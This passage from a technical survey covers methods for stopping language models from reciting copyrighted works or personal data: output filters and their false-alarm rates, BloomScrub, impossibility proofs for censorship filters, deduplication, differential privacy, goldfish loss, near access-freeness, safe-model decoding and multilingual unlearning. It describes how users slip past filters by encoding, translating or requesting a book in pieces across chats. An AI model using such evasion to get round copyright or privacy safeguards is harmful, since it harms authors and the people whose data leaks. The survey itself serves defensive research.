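The 24 instances probably leave out most altered copies, so a meaning-based filter would have more copies to find. But even with ten times as many copies, 89% of the flags from the filter in the middle row would be wrong. A laboratory test can hide this problem, because if half the test cases are copies, more than 99.9% of the same filter's flags are correct.

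A second check removes many false alarms. If an AI judge with the error rates above read one candidate for each of the 2,024 flagged chats, it would confirm about 23 copies and wrongly flag about 110 innocent chats. The share of correct flags would rise to 17%. The real figure could be lower, since the innocent chats that reach the judge are those that most resemble copies.

The user's request can help more than either check. Suppose one in ten requests to recite a named novel leads to a copy. If a filter wrongly flags one innocent chat in 10,000, about 99.9% of its flags on those requests would be correct. A company can therefore apply a strict filter to such requests and a more lenient one elsewhere, although a user can avoid the strict filter by disguising the request.

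Very low error rates are also hard to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that a filter flags fewer than one innocent chat in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 innocent chats with no false alarms. For one in a million, the tester needs about three million. These chats should include book reviews, news summaries, leases and users' own documents, because almost any filter would look good on small talk alone.

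### Rewriting instead of blocking

A false alarm does less harm if the system rewrites a passage instead of blocking the answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, built a filter of this kind, called BloomScrub:

1. Normalize the answer and look up every run of 25 characters in a Bloom filter of protected text. Join overlapping matches into longer quotations.
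2. If a quotation exceeds the limit, such as 50 or 100 characters, give the list of quotations to a language model and ask it to rewrite the answer.
3. Check the new answer, and rewrite it again if necessary.
4. If a long quotation remains after a set number of attempts, refuse to answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on two sets of news articles. The table shows the longest match with the real article in any answer, and a score for factual questions about the articles:

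| Safeguard | Longest match, first set | Longest match, second set | Factual score, first set | Factual score, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 542 characters | 314 characters | 47.9% | 27.7% |
| Standing instruction to the model | 542 | 575 | 44.2% | 27.4% |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 | 47.8% | 27.7% |

BloomScrub removed the long quotations and kept nearly all the facts. It can also leave a long name or title in place when no rewording makes sense, whereas MemFree blocks every forbidden run. The refusal in step 4 lets the system guarantee that no quotation longer than the limit gets through, because a Bloom filter never misses an entry.

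BloomScrub's guarantee covers only wording. The method deliberately preserves meaning, which suits factual news. But a page of a novel rewritten this way would still closely follow the author's scene and dialogue, and a French translation would never trigger the rewriting.

*SCOPE* (2025) controls the model's internal representations instead of checking its finished answers, and measures success mainly by how far the output's embedding is from the source's. It had the highest average win rate, meaning it beat the other methods most often on the same examples and measures, but a win rate doesn't show how many recognizable copies still come out. Neither study measured how often its system would interfere with ordinary chats.

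### What the impossibility results rule out

Two groups of researchers have proved that some filters can't exist. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, make three assumptions about filters that judge an output by its meaning:

- The model can apply any reversible change of form that the user describes.
- The user may know how to reverse a change that the filter doesn't know about.
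- If a text is forbidden, every version that the user can turn back into it is forbidden too.

Under these assumptions, any output could be a disguised version of a forbidden one, so a filter that sees only the output must allow everything or block everything. Glukhov and colleagues note that real models make mistakes when they transform text, although a model that can run programs makes fewer. This all-or-nothing result also doesn't apply to a filter that reads the request along with the answer, since the request may reveal how the text was changed.

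Their second argument applies to every kind of output filter. A user can ask for harmless pieces in separate chats and assemble them later. This is often hard because the user must know which pieces to request and how they fit together, but it is easy for a book, since the pieces go in order. A company could total how much of each work an account has received, but it would have to keep records of what people read, and a user can open several accounts.

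In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that are weaker than the model they guard. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning problems that nobody can solve without a certain amount of computing time. They then prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there can be a model with a set of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. The result applies to prompt filters, and the researchers acknowledge that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way. It shows that no fast prompt filter can be safe for every possible model, but it doesn't show that such filters fail on any particular chatbot.

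They also prove that output filters can fail even with more computing time than the model. For every model, there can be a similar model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the similar model's harmful outputs from the original model's outputs. But they point out that output filters are trivial to build when harmful outputs are easy to recognize.

### What a finite list of works makes possible

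A filter for copied text is often in that easier position because it can compare a readable answer directly with a fixed list of protected works. It doesn't have to predict what someone will do with the answer, as a filter for dangerous advice might. If the company also specifies which changes the filter will undo and how close a match must be, a program can decide every case. BloomScrub's guarantee is an example. The company could add alphabet shifts, lookalike letters and a particular similarity score, and state exactly which outputs the filter will stop.

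Such a guarantee doesn't cover codes that the company didn't anticipate. A filter could reject every answer that it can't recognize as ordinary language or working code, but then it would also block puzzles, passwords and compressed data, and it would still miss codes that produce ordinary-looking sentences. Glukhov and colleagues observe that limiting a model to approved answers would prevent unexpected outputs but make the model much less useful.

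The guarantee also covers only the works in the filter's index. A novelist whose book isn't in it gets no protection, however well the filter compares meanings. Personal data is even harder to protect, because a company would have to collect people's addresses and phone numbers to block them. It could store hashes of the phone numbers instead, but there are few enough possible numbers that someone who obtained an unprotected list of hashes could hash every possible number and look for matches.

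## Reducing what the model can recite

If a model can't recall a passage at all, no change of wording will get that passage past an output filter. Developers can try to prevent recall before or during training, while the model writes, or after training.

### Removing duplicates

Developers usually start by removing duplicates from the training data, which reduced memorized output about tenfold according to the survey mentioned earlier. This also protects against memorized text in translated and encoded answers.

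The benefit depends on how similar two passages must be to count as duplicates. When Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) removed exact copies of certain passages from the training data and retrained their models, the models still completed about 40% of those passages. They also tried a much stricter method, deleting every 50-token stretch of training data that shared even a short run of tokens with one of the passages. At the strictest setting, a run of five tokens, the models completed only about 1%. Some of these were text that a model can predict without having seen it, such as a list of numbers in order.

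A developer couldn't apply that rule to every protected book, because most ordinary pages share a five-token run with some book. Looser rules miss altered copies, from which a model can learn the original. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on altered copies of texts it had never seen. They cut the texts into pieces, replaced many of the tokens with random ones, or switched letters between capitals and lower case. The model then completed the original wording, even though the fine-tuning data contained no long run of it.

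### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Developers usually achieve it by capping each example's influence on the weights and adding random noise during training. Suppose D and D′ are two sets of training data that differ by one example. For every possible model M, the training method must satisfy:

Pr[training on D produces M] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ produces M]

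The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7. If a model trained without a certain letter would reveal that letter's contents once in a billion attempts, a model trained with it would reveal them at most about 2.7 times in a billion. The limit covers anything people later do with the model, so it applies equally to answers in English, French or code, and it still holds if the company publishes the weights.

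However, the guarantee covers one example at a time. If the letter occurs ten times in the data, the factor becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A developer who cuts a novel into 100 training examples has the same problem, because the limit then applies to each piece rather than to the novel as a whole.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, works out what differential privacy can guarantee for copyright. The proof requires a "golden" dataset, in which no more than one item contains expression from any given copyrighted work. A novel and its French translation could not both be in the data. The probability that a user copies something is then at most about:

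e^ε × N × β

Here N is the number of copyrighted works the data draws on, and β is the probability that the same user would have copied a given work using a model that never had access to it. With ε = 1 and 200,000 works, β must be about one in 54 million or lower to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, but considers the result mostly of theoretical interest because the risk grows with N.

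Differentially private training is also computationally challenging for models with billions of parameters and makes them significantly less useful, according to Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*.

### Skipping some tokens during training

The goldfish loss needs less computation. It excludes some tokens from the training loss, so the model still processes them as context but is never trained to predict them. If "possession" is excluded in Austen's first sentence, the model has no training on what follows "a single man in", and a wrong prediction there may lead it away from the original text.

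The method has to skip the same tokens in every copy of a passage, or the model will learn from one copy what it missed in another. Developers can do this by choosing which tokens to skip based on the words just before them. But if those words differ in an altered copy, training may not skip the same token.

Abad and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B, with one token in 16 skipped. They had trained ordinary versions of the model 50 times over on two sets of 3,000 stories, so that the models would memorize them. The scores are averages for the worst 5% of answers:

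| Training | Longest exact match | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, first set of stories | 1,316 characters | 1.00 |
| Goldfish loss, first set | 85 characters | 0.11 |
| Ordinary, second set | 1,142 characters | 1.00 |
| Goldfish loss, second set | 120 characters | 0.16 |

The low BLEU scores suggest that after a wrong guess, the models usually drifted away from the story instead of changing one word and continuing it. The test didn't include requests for a translation or new character names. Since the models were trained to predict 15 of every 16 tokens, they may have learned much of the plot and many of the names.

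### Near access-freeness

Instead of changing what the model learns, a developer can limit how far its answers depend on any one work. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, call this near access-freeness. They compare the model p with a "safe" model that had no access to a protected work C. The strictest version of their definition requires, for every prompt x, every answer y and every protected work C:

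log₂(p(y | x) ÷ safe_C(y | x)) ≤ k

No answer can then be more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be from the safe model. The same limit applies to any group of answers E:

p(E | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(E | x)

E can be the set of all answers substantially similar to C, including translations and versions with new names, so in principle the protection does not depend on wording. The definition also avoids a common false positive of output filters. If a user supplies a lease and asks for a corrected copy, the definition allows the model to reproduce the lease because the safe model would too.

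Short secrets need a much smaller k than novels. With k = 10, the real model can be up to 1,024 times as likely as the safe model to give a particular answer. A long passage that the safe model would produce once in 10⁵⁰ attempts remains extremely unlikely. But if someone is missing only four digits of a phone number, the safe model has a one in 10,000 chance of producing them, and the limit would allow the real model about a 10% chance.

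Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues therefore split the training data into two halves, with each protected work in only one, and train a model on each half. For each possible answer, they take the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the first model recites a memorized poem half the time, the second recites a different poem half the time, and otherwise both write the same new verses. Neither model ever recites the other's poem, so the smaller probability is zero for both poems and the combined model writes only the new verses.

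### Objections to the definition

Cohen proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still let users copy its training data word for word. The limit applies to each answer separately, so a user can collect a little information from each of many answers. If every answer revealed one bit, about 12,500 answers would be enough to reconstruct a 300-word page. The models in this proof are contrived, but users can easily request a book in pieces.

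A second proof concerns the two-model method, for which k can vary with the prompt. Cohen constructs a training method that leads the combined model to output a whole work when the prompt describes the work's ideas but uses none of its wording. For that prompt, the method's bound on k is too loose to give a useful guarantee. The construction is artificial, but the fine-tuned models described earlier also recited novels from plot summaries. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings.

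There are legal objections too. Copyright law does not excuse copying just because the defendant could have copied the same text from somewhere else. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) adds that a model may have learned a work's expression from another work that incorporates it, even if it was never trained on the original. For example, a "safe" model that was not trained on a novel may still have been trained on a review containing a long extract. To rule this out, the developer again has to find altered copies in the training data.

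### Decoding with two models

Computing the smaller probability for every complete answer would take too long, so practical methods combine the models one token at a time. In tests by Abad and colleagues, a simple version performed badly because it didn't account for which model had dominated the answer so far. Their method, CP-Fuse, gives that model less weight for the next token.

The tests of CP-Fuse used Python programs and models that had memorized the code. MemFree, the method that blocks exact runs of tokens, reduced the longest matches from about 1,400 characters to about 160, but JPlag, a plagiarism checker that ignores variable names, still found 96% to 99% similarity. With CP-Fuse, JPlag found 3%. CP-Fuse therefore also reduced copying with renamed variables, at least where the two models it combines had memorized entirely different programs. It solved 47% of a set of programming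 problems, compared with 32% for MemFree, which sometimes broke programs by changing a variable name.

TokenSwap, from *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025), needs only a small second model, which sets the relative probabilities of common words such as "in" and "of". Suppose the main model gives "in" a probability of 79% and "of" 1%, while the small model gives each 20%. TokenSwap keeps the main model's total of 80% but divides it in the small model's proportions, so each word gets 40%. Thirteen of the 23 words in Austen's sentence are common words of this kind, so a recitation has many chances to go wrong. A phone number contains no such words, so TokenSwap doesn't change the main model's probabilities for its digits.

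He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, use a small safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Their method works as follows:

1. Set a budget for how far the answer may diverge from the safe model. Reduce it if the main model finds parts of the prompt much more predictable than the safe model does, as it would with a famous opening.
2. For each new token, combine the two models' probabilities, staying as close to the main model as the budget allows.
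3. Subtract the divergence used, and carry any unused budget forward.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers measured copying and fluency on continuations of 16 copyrighted novels, and factual accuracy on short biographies:

| Method | Average longest copied run | Fluency (1 to 5) | Correct facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 10.7 words | 4.04 | 52% |
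| Safe model alone | 1.7 words | 3.02 | 9% |
| Instruction not to copy | 10.0 words | 3.97 | 52% |
| MemFree, n = 10 | 7.6 words | 3.92 | 51% |
| CP-Fuse | 2.3 words | 3.21 | 20% |
| TokenSwap | 2.6 words | 3.77 | 44% |
| Anchored Decoding, budget of 1 per token | 1.7 words | 3.77 | 43% |
| Anchored Decoding, budget of 2 per token | 1.9 words | 3.93 | 52% |
| Anchored Decoding, budget of 5 per token | 3.5 words | 4.02 | 53% |

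CP-Fuse is at a disadvantage here because its designers intended it for two equally capable models. With a budget of 2, Anchored Decoding almost eliminated the extra copying with little loss of quality. It made Llama about 1.1 times slower.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results because it limits the average divergence, not the probability of each answer. If the budget is in natural logarithms, 5 per token is enough to recite a whole passage whose correct tokens have a typical probability of 0.7% in the safe model, and ordinary prose is usually more predictable than that. With a budget of 1, the typical probability would have to be 37%, so the budget would run out partway through most passages, but the model also gets fewer facts right.

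He and colleagues also counted how often generated stories reused a novel's characters, and Anchored Decoding again offered the best balance between preventing copying and preserving fluency. They didn't test translated requests. The method should also restrain a recitation in French, since the safe model wouldn't predict the page in any language. But a safe model that writes poor French would also restrict harmless French answers.

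### Unlearning a work after training

Unlearning tries to change a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the unwanted text less likely, but it can ruin the model. Lizzo and Heck (2026) report in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* that gradient ascent reduced Llama 3's score for general usefulness from 0.62 to zero. Their own method, UNLEARN, finds and removes the part of the weights associated with the unwanted facts, and it left the score at 0.60.

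In these tests, researchers teach a model facts about invented authors, then erase some of the facts and compare the result with a model that never learned the erased ones. After Lizzo and Heck erased facts in English, the model passed in English, Spanish, Italian, and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its usual script. When they erased the facts in Hindi instead, the effect didn't carry over consistently to other languages.

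Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested 174 combinations of language and script. They measured how much of the learned knowledge each method removed:

removal = 1 − (p_after − p_never) ÷ (p_before − p_never)

The three values are the probabilities of the correct answer after unlearning, in a model that never learned the fact, and before unlearning. If they are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, removal is 75%. The researchers stopped each method once it had removed about 95% in the language used for unlearning, then tested the others:

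| Method | Same language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 49% |
| GradDiff | 100% | 96% | 111% | 26% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 75% |

A figure above 100% means the correct answer became less likely than in a model that never learned it. The results in the last two columns can look worse than they are, because the models had learned little in those languages to begin with. On average, learning a fact had raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in the original language, but by only 0.09 when both the question and the answer were in another language.

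Unlearning could leave a fact almost intact when the question was written differently. In one example, the researchers erased a fact using Hindi questions in Latin letters. The probability of the correct answer to such a question fell from 0.54 to under 0.001, but for the same question in Hindi script it fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Wording also mattered within English. After unlearning, the correct answer had a probability of 0.83 when the request began "Tell me the full name", compared with 0.62 for "What is the full name".

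An exact-match test can also miss knowledge that remains after erasure. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that for many erased facts, models seldom gave the exact answer but often gave one close to it in meaning. None of the six methods tested could reliably control which languages the erasure affected.

This is partly because models store some knowledge in a form shared between languages and some separately for each language. When Lizzo and Heck removed the shared part, the model lost the knowledge in every language they tested. Removing a part specific to one language mainly affected that language. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found further evidence of shared storage. Models that answered badly in the language of the question did much better when told to answer in the language they had learned the facts in.

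Skow and colleagues found that erasing the facts in every language did more damage to the model's other knowledge. They instead erase the facts in a few languages, chosen so that the erasure should spread furthest to the others. This left 8% to 27% less knowledge of the facts in the remaining languages than choosing languages without such guidance. The approach also helped with real news articles in eight languages.

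None of these studies tested requests for erased material under changed names, and most tested short facts, not long passages. A tester could fill this gap by requesting an erased scene in its original wording, then with new character names, then in translation. The tester should make the same requests of a model that was not trained on the book, and repeat them after fine-tuning the model with the erased material, because fine-tuning can bring back text that a model seemed unable to recite.

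### Choosing a method

| Method | Main cost | Guarantee | Filter still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Searching the training data | None | For famous works and altered copies |
| Differential privacy | More computing and a weaker model | Limits the effect of each training example | For text that occurs many times |
| Skipping tokens | Slightly less learning from each text | None | For near copies and retellings |
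| Decoding with a safe model | A second model and slower answers | Limits each answer's divergence from the safe model | For text collected over many answers |
| Unlearning | Damage to related knowledge, and new work for each request | None | For the erased work, in every language |

A developer training a new model should remove duplicates from the training data, whatever other methods they use. Differential privacy makes most sense for a smaller model trained on medical records or private messages, where each record occurs once and even a short leak does harm. It suits famous novels poorly because their text occurs in so many places. For a finished model, there is better evidence for decoding with a safe model than for unlearning, but decoding this way protects only a service the company runs itself. Anyone who downloads published weights can leave the safe model out, so a company that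 plans to publish them has to rely on what it does during training or on unlearning.

A business that rents a model from another company usually can't use any of these methods. It can only ask which ones the supplier used, test the model and add its own filter. Even a model that has memorized nothing needs a filter if it can look up web pages.
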